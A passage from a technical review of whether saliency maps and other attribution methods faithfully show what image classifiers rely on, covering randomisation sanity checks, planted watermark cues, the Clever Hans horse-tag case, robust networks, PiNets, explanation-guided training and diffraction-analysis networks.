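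Bilodeau and colleagues advise defining the task precisely and then querying the model directly. To learn whether a network responds to a watermark, for example, someone could randomly change the watermark's pixels many times and check whether the output changes. Suppose the watermark has ten pixels, each value can change by up to 5%, and there is a known limit on how steeply the output can change. About 20,000 evaluations would then give a better than 90% chance of detecting a response of more than 1%, with no false alarms. Their formula requires only about five evaluations for one pixel, but each extra pixel multiplies that number by about 2.5, so this approach can't cover a whole photograph. Narrower questions can take far fewer evaluations. Checking whether the network still classifies an image as a cow after someone replaces the grass with sand takes one evaluation per edited photograph.

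## Do saliency maps pass tests in which the right answer is known?

For an ordinary photograph, nobody knows for certain which pixels a network used, so nobody can check whether its saliency map is correct. Researchers have tried to work around this problem by replacing a network's learned weights with random numbers to see whether its maps change, and by planting a cue in the training images to see whether the maps highlight it.

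### Maps of a network that has learned nothing

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from last to first, and compared each new map with the original. A map that hardly changes can't help anyone find faults in what the network learned. In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network has learned no real connection between images and classes, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

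The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps barely changed even when every weight was random. This method is a variant of the gradient that discards negative values at each ReLU neuron on the way back to the pixels. For gradient times input and integrated gradients, the rank correlation between old and new maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers became random if the comparison kept the signs of the scores. But the maps stayed similar if it ignored the signs, and a person could still make out the bird in the photograph after several rounds of randomisation.

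One reason is that both methods give black pixels a score of 0, so their maps of a white digit on a black background trace the digit whatever the network's weights are.

Convolution can have a similar effect. Suppose a network slides one random filter along a row of pixels. Each ReLU neuron takes twice the pixel on its right minus the pixel on its left, and the network adds up the neurons' outputs. If the brightness drops from 1 to 0.2 at one point, only the neuron that straddles the drop has a negative total (2 × 0.2 − 1 = −0.6), so it outputs 0. Away from the ends of the row, the gradient is then 1 at every pixel except the two beside the drop, where it is 2 and −1. The map marks the edge even though the filter is random. Adebayo and colleagues found that some methods' maps looked strikingly like the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained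 model.

### Objections to the randomisation test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that some of these results depended on the choice of images. The digit images contain only a digit, and many ImageNet photographs show one centred object. On such images, a method could highlight the object both for a random network that responds to whatever is in the image and for a trained network that recognises the object. Similar maps therefore don't necessarily show that the method failed.

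Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which a trained network and a random one should respond to different places. One task paired an object from one group, such as an espresso, with one from another, such as a baboon, and only the first object determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted both objects for the random network but only the espresso for the trained one. So the method's maps do depend on what a network has learned, at least on some tasks. However, Yona and Greenfeld judged this from example maps, and the two networks' maps may still look the same for a photograph of a single object.

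Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to the measure of similarity. A common one, the structural similarity index (SSIM), contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

Here σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps within a small patch, σ_AB is their covariance, and C is a small constant. If both variances are 1 and C is negligible, the formula gives 0.5 for a covariance of 0.5 and 0 for a covariance of 0. Independent noise maps have a covariance near 0, so a method that drew random noise would get a nearly perfect score for changing when the weights change. Plain gradients are noisy, which may partly explain why they did so well.

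A different test gave nearly the opposite ranking. Binder and colleagues blurred the patches that each method scored highest in a photograph and measured how far the network's confidence fell. Guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) did better than the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients.

They also argue that a good map should partly survive randomisation of the upper layers. If the lower layers ignore part of an image, random upper layers can't use that part either. Random layers also tend to pass on the activations that were already strong. Suppose one group of activations is at least ten times as strong as another group of the same size, and a neuron in the next layer gives them all random weights. By their theorem, the chance that the strong group adds a positive amount and the weak group adds even more is at most about 3%.

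Several of these researchers helped to invent LRP, so they had an interest in the outcome, but the point about noise follows from the formula. They accept that the test can show whether a map depends on the weights at all, but object to using its scores to rank the methods that pass.

### Networks that must use a planted cue

To test whether a map highlights the right pixels, researchers need a network whose cue they already know, because a map can pass the randomisation test and still highlight the wrong ones. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, built an early set of such networks and found that some methods were more likely than others to highlight features that mattered little. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, point out that with that design the experimenter may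 still not know what the map should show, because when two cues both predict the label, a network may use only one.

Zhou and colleagues randomly labelled photographs of two similar bird species, then altered a region of every image labelled positive, for example by blurring it or adding a watermark. This made every other cue useless, so a network could do better than guessing on new images only by detecting the alteration. Of 100 networks, 70 were more than 95% accurate, and a correct map for any of these should have nearly all of its total score within the altered region.

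None of the five methods tested came close to this consistently. SHAP did best, putting an average of 69% of the score in regions that covered 40% of the image, where a random map would put 40%. The maps were often better at showing that a watermark was present than that it was absent, even though its absence was the evidence for a negative answer. SHAP also did better with large watermarks than with small ones, which people most need help finding.

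A target of nearly 100% may be too strict for some alterations. A network may detect an unusually bright region by comparing it with its surroundings, in which case the model uses the surrounding pixels as suppressors. This matters less for a watermark, which a network can recognise from its shape.

Zhou and colleagues applied the same approach to text, editing beer reviews so that only the articles, "a" or "the", determined the label. They then examined attention scores, the weights a text network uses to combine words, which people sometimes read as a measure of importance. The network was more than 97% accurate, which required using the articles, but they received only 8.6% of the attention, hardly more than their 7.9% share of the words. They advise developers to test a method first on a network that is certain to use a known cue.

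### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Saliency maps would be most useful for finding shortcuts that nobody has thought of, since a developer who knows about a watermark can remove it and see whether the network's answer changes. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested whether maps can do this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They linked one class to a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They then added the cue to images that the network had put in other classes, and counted the network as relying on the cue if more than 85% of those images moved into the linked class. For the comparison networks, the figure was below 10%.

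When the image contained the tag, the maps of tag-reliant networks looked fairly similar to an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. On the dog photographs, their SSIM with this ideal ranged from 0.71 to 0.88, depending on the method. But the maps of networks that ignored the tag scored 0.73 to 0.81, and for the plain gradient they scored higher than those of tag-reliant networks, at 0.76 compared with 0.71. The gap was wider on the hand X-rays, at 0.65 to 0.81 for tag-reliant networks and 0.46 to 0.61 for the others. The noise problem with SSIM matters less in these comparisons than in rankings of methods, because they keep the method fixed. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

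A user who doesn't suspect the tag might also look only at images without it, where a map can't highlight it. For every method except guided backpropagation, the maps of tag-reliant and normal networks on such images had an SSIM of 0.32 to 0.42, which is fairly weak similarity by the paper's rule of thumb. The maps did differ, but most users have only one network and couldn't work out from its maps what the difference was.

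Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For a classifier that relied on a shortcut, the median rating was 4 with no explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps, which average the gradient over noisy copies of the image. The maps raised some doubt, but not enough for people to reject the classifier. Adding a warning about possible shortcuts to the maps did not change the median. It fell to 2 only when people had both the warning and TCAV, a method that measures how much an output depends on a concept the user names. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more hopefully, that some explanations may be able to reveal unknown shortcuts.

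### A watermark on cats and dogs

Clark and colleagues tested most directly whether saliency maps show what a network has learned about a cue. They trained small convolutional networks to tell cats from dogs, using three versions of the same photographs of 4,800 cats and 4,800 dogs. In the class-linked version, a pale, translucent logo partly covered 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures. In the balanced version, the logo appeared on half of the pictures of each animal. The third version had no logo.

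The class-linked networks learned the shortcut. Clark and colleagues measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a network ranks a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture. These networks' AUROC was 0.92 on new images with the same link between logo and class, but only 0.79 when the logo was balanced. It was 0.86 without logos, probably because a missing logo lowers every picture's dog score, which disturbs the ranking less than a balanced logo does. The balanced networks scored about 0.89 on all three kinds of test image.

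Clark and colleagues then set out competing predictions. If maps highlight cues that predict the label, the class-linked networks should give the watermark by far the highest scores. If maps also highlight suppressors, the balanced networks should score it nearly as high. If maps highlight anything unfamiliar, only the networks trained without the watermark should score it highly. If maps highlight anything conspicuous, all three kinds of network should score it highly whenever the test image contains it. The researchers also allowed that several of these explanations, or none, might be right.

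They divided the average size of the scores on the watermark's pixels by the average size over the whole image, so a ratio of 1 means that the watermark got no special emphasis. The table gives this ratio for watermarked test images. Deconvolution is closely related to guided backpropagation, gradient SHAP approximates Shapley values, and the two kinds of LRP use different rules for dividing a neuron's share among its inputs.

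| | Class-linked in training | Balanced in training | Absent in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| LRP-ε | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.0 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Edge filter (no network) | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

On the same photographs without the watermark, the same area scored between 1.0 and 1.2 with every method and every kind of training. The results were similar for a watermark that moved from picture to picture.

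The presence of the watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in these ratios (R²). Whether the watermark had been linked to a class or balanced across classes in training explained only 2% to 3%. Including the networks trained without watermarks raises the second figure to between 8% and 31%, but this doesn't help detect shortcuts, because the watermark scored highest in those networks.

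The 3% figure understates the information in the maps, because the calculation pools images with and without the watermark and counts the large gap between them as variation that training can't explain. Adding the watermark raised the LRP-αβ ratio by about 1.0 in the class-linked networks and 0.7 in the balanced ones, so the increase was about 40% larger in the class-linked networks. For integrated gradients, it was 14% larger. Someone comparing the two networks might notice this difference, but someone with a single network and a ratio of 2 could not tell whether it had learned the watermark as a shortcut, learned to disregard it or been trained without it.

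### Edges or brightness?

The edge filter in the table subtracts four times a pixel's value from the sum of its four neighbours. It emphasised the watermark about as much as the maps of the balanced networks did. To test whether edges or brightness mattered more, Clark and colleagues reversed the colour code, so that 1 meant dark and 0 meant bright. This kept all the edges and hardly changed the networks' accuracy. Yet adding the watermark now lowered the watermark's ratio for gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, and for integrated gradients in the class-linked and balanced networks. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still gave it extra emphasis.

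The choice of baseline can explain this reversal in integrated gradients, because a baseline of zero favours bright pixels under the normal code and dark pixels under the reversed code. Part of what Clark and colleagues call salience is therefore an effect of the baseline.

A second experiment gave a similar result. Clark and colleagues darkened half of a set of animal photographs and brightened half of a set of vehicle photographs. Networks trained on them relied heavily on brightness, and their AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when brightness no longer matched the class. But for four of the five methods, the share of the score given to lightness, rather than hue and saturation, rose and fell with the test image's brightness regardless of how the network had been trained. Only deconvolution behaved as it should, responding to the changes in brightness only when the training data had linked them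 to class.

### How far the watermark study reaches

The study's standard of correctness is the watermark's role in training, which isn't the same as whether a network responds to it. The networks that had never seen a watermark hadn't learned to ignore it, and their AUROC fell from 0.90 on clean images to 0.85 on images with class-linked watermarks. The maps' high scores for the watermark in these networks may therefore be accurate. The balanced networks are better evidence against the maps because their performance hardly changed, but even they may use the watermark's pixels to cancel its effect on the animal underneath. Measuring how much each network's logits change when the watermark is added would help to separate these cases.

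Taking the absolute value of every score may also hide a difference between the networks. If two watermark pixels score +3 and −3, their combined contribution is 0, but the study's total is 6. A network that had learned to cancel the watermark could look like one that relied on it. People often view maps without signs, so the result applies to common practice. Signed scores might separate the networks better, though.

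The study's results also don't extend to every kind of saliency map, because it left out the plain gradient and Grad-CAM, which passed the 2018 randomisation tests. The results do agree with the earlier ones for the methods it included. These were integrated gradients, whose unsigned maps had looked much the same after randomisation, and a close relative of guided backpropagation, a method that failed those tests.

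Finally, all the networks had the same simple design, with three convolutional layers, so larger networks and vision transformers could give different results. The methods also ran with their default settings. Clark and colleagues defend the defaults by arguing that tuning a method requires knowing the right answer, which people looking for an unknown shortcut don't have.

### The horse and the watermark

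These findings cast doubt on the best-known success of saliency maps. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) used LRP to examine a classifier that recognised horses in a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. For some pictures, the map highlighted the lower left corner instead of the horse. That corner contained a source tag. About a fifth of the horse pictures had this tag, and nobody had noticed it in the dataset before.

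Clark and colleagues argue that the map alone could not have shown that the classifier relied on the tag, because LRP also highlights a watermark when the network has learned nothing from it. The discovery may have depended as much on the tag being conspicuous as on the classifier using it, though people often cite this case as proof that maps can reveal what a model has learned.

But Lapuschkin and colleagues also tested the classifier on edited pictures, using the map to decide what to edit. The classifier became much less confident when they cut the tag out of horse pictures, and its answer changed from "car" to "horse" when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari. These results show that the classifier used the tag, whether or not LRP is reliable.

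The classifier was also an older kind of model, not a neural network. This Fisher vector classifier summarises local patterns in an image and applies a linear rule to the summary. Lapuschkin and colleagues also examined a neural network on the same task, and its map highlighted the horse and rider. Cutting out the tag barely changed the network's output. A method that responded only to conspicuous marks should have highlighted the tag for both models, so the contrast is some evidence for LRP. But the comparison isn't clean, because the two models needed different LRP rules and the published maps are a selection of examples.

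Another finding in the same study is harder to explain as the maps simply highlighting conspicuous marks. Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped the neural network's maps by similarity and found an unexpected group among the aeroplanes, in which the network was using the padding added to make each picture square. In aeroplane pictures, this padding was mostly plain blue, copied from the sky at the border. An edge filter would highlight little of it, although a method that favours bright pixels might still pick it out. The researchers had missed the padding when they inspected the maps by eye. After noticing it through the grouping, they changed how they padded the pictures, and the network's output changed strongly.

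## Which models and methods give explanations that match what the network uses?

Lapuschkin and colleagues checked their maps by editing pictures, but people more often judge a map by whether it highlights something sensible. An explanation is plausible if it looks right to people and faithful if it matches what the network uses. A map can be one without being the other. Researchers have tried to make maps both plausible and faithful by changing the network, the attribution method or the training.

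### Readable gradients in robust networks

The plain gradient of a standard image network usually looks like speckle, but the same calculation on a robust network often traces the object. In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas and Bordt (2023) attribute this difference to how a network behaves off the surface on which natural images lie. The gradient has one part along the surface, which describes changes from one natural image to another, and one part off it, which mostly describes changes that look like noise. If the output responds much less to changes off the surface than along it, the off-surface part is small and the gradient looks like a natural change to the image.

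In the earlier example with the score x₁ + 3x₂, where x₂ was always 0 in training, the gradient (1, 3) points 72 degrees away from the surface. If training for robustness reduces the second weight to 0.2, the angle falls to 11 degrees, while the scores of natural images stay the same.

Srinivas and Bordt tested networks made robust by adversarial training, a penalty on the size of the gradient, or randomised smoothing, which averages a network's outputs over noisy copies of the input. They measured readability by comparing each network's gradients with those of a generative model, which has learned what natural images look like. Networks that were more robust off the surface than along it generally had more readable gradients.

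They also proved that the best possible classifier has this kind of robustness. A simple case suggests why. Suppose every image is a point on the surface plus some noise, and the noise has the same distribution in every class. Then the image's probability among cows and its probability among camels share a factor for the noise. The best classifier depends on the ratio of these probabilities, and the shared factor cancels, so the classifier ignores the noise.

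More robustness doesn't always help. Srinivas and Bordt distinguish three levels. Weak robustness leaves much of the speckle. In the middle range, the network behaves much like the best classifier. An excessively robust network also stops responding to changes along the surface, including some that turn one class into another, and loses accuracy.

The robust network's map looks different because the network is different, not because the map is a more accurate measurement. In both networks, the gradient is exactly the slope of the output. In the earlier bell-curve example, the robust classifier's gradient was closer to the line between the class means, but the best classifier's gradient correctly showed that it depended on a faint cue. Maps from a robust copy of a network therefore explain the copy rather than the original.

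Adversarial training removes some misleading marks. When Shah and colleagues placed a cue in one of several possible positions, the robust network's map marked only that position. But the comparison with a generative model can't detect a map that looks natural but is wrong, because it tests whether a gradient resembles a change to a natural image, and such a change may not help separate the classes.

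### Softer gates

Satkiewicz suspects that standard networks have readable gradients too, and that noise from their ReLU neurons hides them. Satkiewicz (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on ReLU Networks*, treats each neuron as a gate that is open (1) when its total is positive and closed (0) otherwise. While the gates stay fixed, the network is linear, and its gradient is the product

yᵀ · G_L · W_L · … · G₁ · W₁

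where each W holds a layer's weights, each G has that layer's gates on its diagonal, and y holds the weights of the chosen class. Multiplied out, this is a sum over paths, where a path takes one neuron from each layer. A path counts in full if all its gates are open, so a neuron with a total of 0.01 matters as much as one with a total of 10. A tiny change to the image can close the first neuron's gate and delete every path through it.

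Satkiewicz's method, called excitation pullbacks, replaces the hard gates with values between 0 and 1 that give less weight to weakly active neurons. It changes the gates only on the way back to the pixels, so the network's outputs stay the same. For example, if the gate is 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z is the neuron's total, a path through three neurons with totals of 3 gets a weight of 0.95³, or about 0.86. A path through three neurons with totals of 0.1 gets about 0.14. Hard gates would give both paths a weight of 1.

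On three standard ImageNet networks, the resulting maps looked much like parts of objects. When Satkiewicz adjusted a photograph's pixel values in five steps in the direction of a pullback, recognisable features of the target class appeared, even when the photograph showed something else.

It is harder to say whether these maps match what the network uses. For very small changes, no direction raises a logit faster than the true gradient, so a pullback is a worse guide to how the logit responds to them. It could be a better guide to larger changes, which open and close many gates. Also, multiplying a pullback by the image gives the output of a network with soft gates, rather than that of the network that classified the image.

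To bridge this gap, Satkiewicz hypothesises that the pattern of open and closed gates largely settles during training and is reflected in the size of the neurons' totals. If so, a kernel machine built on the settled pattern mostly determines the network's answer, and the pullback approximates that machine's gradient. Satkiewicz expects the hypothesis to hold only partly and calls the theory preliminary and partly speculative, but cites the look of the maps as a sign that the hypothesis may be true. This is weak support, because guided backpropagation also alters the backward pass and draws clear pictures, yet it failed the randomisation test. Excitation pullbacks need to pass that test, and a planted cue would be a harder one.

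### Networks that add up their own explanation

Another approach is to build the explanation into the network. Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, argue that most attribution methods rationalise an answer after the fact. Their design, the PiNet, calculates each class's score as

a + b × sum of πᵢ(x)·zᵢ

Here zᵢ is a quantity a person can interpret, such as the value of pixel i, a and b are adjustable constants, and πᵢ(x) is a coefficient that the network computes for each image. An encoder summarises the image, a decoder turns the summary into a map of coefficients, and the network multiplies the original pixels by this map. Because the map is a step in the calculation, a person can verify each pixel's contribution by multiplication.

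A PiNet's pixel contributions add up exactly to its score, but this doesn't guarantee that they show what the network detected. By Satkiewicz's formula, the output of any ReLU network without added constants equals the sum of its gradient times its input, so gradient times input has the same form as a PiNet's explanation. Lobet and Chiaromonte object that an ordinary network never uses its gradient to compute the answer. But a PiNet can also compute its answer before it produces the map. Suppose the encoder has already given "circle" a score of 4, and the image has 100 pixels of brightness 1. The decoder can give every pixel a coefficient of 0.04. The contributions then add up to exactly 4, but the map shows nothing about what the encoder detected.

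Something similar happened in their own tests on ToyShapes, a set of artificial images with known relevant pixels. A PiNet with a very simple decoder classified the images accurately, but its maps scored close to chance. They calculated each map's score by multiplying the share of relevant signal it captured by the share of irrelevant signal it filtered out. A map that captures 90% of the relevant signal and filters out 80% of the irrelevant signal scores 0.72, and one that marks everything scores 0.

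PiNets scored much higher with a better decoder, which builds up the map from coarse to fine. They beat Grad-CAM when the researchers used both methods' maps unadjusted. When the researchers tuned the threshold for what counted as highlighted, PiNets needed extra techniques, such as combining several networks, just to match Grad-CAM. Training with pixel-level labels gave the best maps.

Lobet and Chiaromonte recognise that a map can leave out something the network uses, even when the network is designed to include the map in its calculation. For example, a litter box beside a cat could raise the coefficients on the cat's pixels, and the map would then highlight the cat while the answer depended partly on the litter box. To check for this, they change the input by multiplying the image by its map, which suppresses whatever the map doesn't highlight, and run the network on the result. If the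 answer or the map changes, the network was using something the map left out.

### Training on marked regions

If people can mark the part of an image that should matter, they can use the marks in training. Explanation-guided learning adds a second term to the loss:

total loss = classification loss + λ × mismatch between map and marked region

λ sets how much weight the map gets. The hope is that a network whose map falls on the object will also rely on the object. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) tested this in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* with pictures of clothing pasted onto CIFAR-10 photographs. They added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the corner, a kind of background linked to the label, or a tint over the whole image. In the strongest version, the shortcut matched the label 95% of the time.

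Two of the four training methods acted directly on the explanation map. One penalised any gradient outside the garment, and the other rewarded maps that matched the garment's outline. The other two methods changed the training images. One added images showing only the garment, and the other discouraged confident answers on images where the garment was missing.

The map methods increased the share of the map's score that fell on the garment by up to 14 percentage points on average. But when the shortcut no longer predicted the label, they raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points, while changing the images raised it by up to 4.8 points. Nearly all of the benefit from changing the images came from training on the garment alone. This helped most clearly with the coloured square and strongly linked backgrounds, and less with the tint, which also covers the garment and so remains after masking. Using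 all four methods together didn't combine their benefits.

Even these modest gains are somewhat inflated, because Dembinsky and colleagues chose λ by accuracy on the test images without a working shortcut, which a developer who doesn't know the shortcut wouldn't have. On data with no shortcut, guidance made no noticeable difference.

Saturation is one reason a penalty on the gradient may improve the map more than the network's behaviour. If the coloured square is strong enough that the output has levelled off, the gradient there is 0 and the penalty has no effect, yet removing the square would still lower the output. Training can reduce the penalty by flattening the output around each image while the network still depends on the square. Dembinsky and colleagues did not test this explanation, but their map during training was the plain gradient, the method saturation affects most directly.

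### Are more capable networks easier to understand?

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, tested whether better vision models also learn features closer to human concepts. They compared two vision transformers trained on labelled images with four foundation models, which learn from captions or unlabelled images and serve as a base for many tasks. They used sparse autoencoders to extract features from each model and chose the ones that mattered most for its classification of 559 varied photographs.

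For each feature, people saw nine photographs that strongly activated it, heatmaps of where it responded, and an artificial image designed to activate it. Some then clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new photograph, and others described the feature in words. The clicks were scored from 0 to 100, with 50 being chance level.

| | Click score | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence (out of 5) |
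|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled images, small | 80.3 | 0.49 | 3.43 |
| Labelled images, standard size | 86 | 0.52 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71 | 0.43 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.46 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.44 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.44 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models did worse than the model of the same size trained on labelled images. People were most confident about DINOv2 but were worst at locating its features, so confidence is a poor guide to which models people understand.

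Colin and colleagues found no correlation between these scores and how well the models performed other tasks. With only six models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed a moderate correlation in either direction. The scores were higher for models whose features responded to small areas and whose broad categories resembled people's. Colin and colleagues see DINOv3 as encouraging because its training promotes local features, although CLIP's click score was just as high and its training doesn't have that aim.

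Their method also corrects a fault in earlier comparisons, in which people chose which of two new images activated a feature. People could apparently rule out the wrong image without understanding the feature. When Colin and colleagues replaced the informative examples with uninformative ones, people should have scored 50% by chance, but they scored 60% for one model and 54% for another. Correcting for this reversed the two models' ranking.

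The study measures whether people can understand a feature, which is separate from whether an explanation is faithful. A model may use a feature that people can't name, and a faithful map of that feature would be of little help to readers.

### Changing the cue and measuring the output

The direct alternative is to alter or remove a suspected cue and record how the logits change. This tests faithfulness without relying on whether a map looks right. Its main weakness is that the edited image may be unlike anything in the training data, and the network's behaviour on such images is partly arbitrary.

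The score x₁ + 3x₂ shows how large this error can be. Suppose x₁ is the cue, which equals 1 in a given photograph, and x₂ is a pattern that never occurs in natural images, such as a sharp seam around a pasted patch. Removing the cue cleanly lowers the score from 1 to 0. But if the edit leaves a seam with x₂ = 0.3, the score only falls to 0.9, and the experimenter concludes that the cue hardly matters. If the seam has x₂ = −0.3, the score falls to −0.9, and the cue seems nearly twice as important as it is.

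A control edit can show whether the model is responding to the seam left by editing rather than to the missing cue. An experimenter who replaces grass with sand can also replace it with other grass, which leaves a similar seam but keeps the cue. If the logits change as much, the seam caused the change. It also helps to add the cue to other images. Lapuschkin and colleagues found that the horse score fell when they cut out the horse tag and rose when they pasted it in, so an editing artefact would have had to cause both changes.

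Dembinsky and colleagues used two tests that differ in just this respect. In one, they assigned the shortcuts at random and measured accuracy on complete images. Even in the strongest version, 5% of the training images had a shortcut that didn't match the label, so the network had met such combinations before. In the other, they showed the network only the garment or only the shortcut and calculated

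foreground preference = accuracy on garments alone − accuracy on shortcuts alone

A network with 70% on the first and 40% on the second would have a preference of 30 points. Training on garments alone increased reliance on the garment by this measure. However, the ordinary network, unlike this one, had never seen images with everything but the garment removed, so part of the increase may come from familiarity with masked images. The accuracy gains on complete images don't have this problem, so they are better evidence that the network's behaviour changed.

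### A network that read the noise

X-ray diffraction is an example of how maps and interventions work together on a scientific problem. When X-rays hit a metal, its regularly spaced atoms scatter them mostly in certain directions, leaving bright marks called Bragg reflections on a detector. The positions and brightness of these marks indicate which crystal structures, or phases, the metal contains.

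Radar Digital's *AI uses noise to analyze X-rays accurately, study indicates* (2026) describes a study that Redad Mehdi and colleagues at Case Western Reserve University published in *Communications Materials* in October. Two networks estimated the proportions of two phases in a titanium alloy. One had first trained on ImageNet photographs, and the other had also trained on simulated diffraction patterns. Both then trained on 250 measured patterns and reached similarly high accuracy in conventional tests. Robustness tests and attention maps showed that the first network used background texture and pixel noise, while the second relied on the Bragg reflections.

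Noise can predict composition if the two changed together in the recorded patterns. Heating this alloy changes the balance between its phases and can change the background. If the measured patterns came from samples at different temperatures, the background would be a cue to composition, like the metal token in the pneumonia scans. Testing the model on new patterns from the same experiment wouldn't reveal whether it relied on this cue. Researchers can remove the link by simulating patterns, because they can then vary the composition independently of the background. *Exploring 2D X-Ray Diffraction Phase Fraction Analysis with Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Yue, Mehdi and colleagues, describes earlier simulations of this alloy's patterns by some of the same team.

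The maps alone would have been weak evidence against the first network, because a region that looks like background may contain a signal. In *LiNiO2/NiO Phase Prediction Using Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), a network distinguished two nickel compounds by electron diffraction, a similar technique. For one pattern, Grad-CAM highlighted an area that seemed empty, and the highlight moved with the pattern when the researchers shifted it. When they redrew both compounds' patterns with faint spots as visible as strong ones, spots appeared in that area. The two compounds' spots overlapped almost perfectly there, so the network can't have used their positions to distinguish the compounds, though it might have used their relative brightness.

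A map that highlights the reflections doesn't prove that the network uses physically meaningful features either. *Knowledge-Driven XRD Phase Identification via Multi-View Retrieval and Explanation* (2026) averaged unsigned integrated gradients for each class of crystal, found that similar crystals had similar maps, and inferred that its network uses such features. But with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients give tall peaks large scores even if the network is equally sensitive to every part of the input. Similar crystals have similar peaks, so their maps could be similar regardless of what the network had learned. *SPEAR* (2026) warns that explanations of such data often follow irrelevant signal intensity.

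Suppressors are another complication, because a network that measures reflections properly should also use the background. If a reflection reads 12 and the area around it reads 5, the reflection itself contributes 7, and a good network has to subtract the background to get that value. Its map could mark the background heavily for the same reason that the earlier map marked the second sensor.

A well-chosen edit to the pattern can show whether a network subtracts the background or uses a shortcut. Brightening the whole pattern by 3 raises the readings from 12 and 5 to 15 and 8. The difference is still 7, so a network that subtracts the background should give the same answer, while a network that estimates composition from the background level itself would change its estimate. Brightening only the area around the reflection would reduce the difference to 4 and change both networks' estimates,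 so that edit would not distinguish them.
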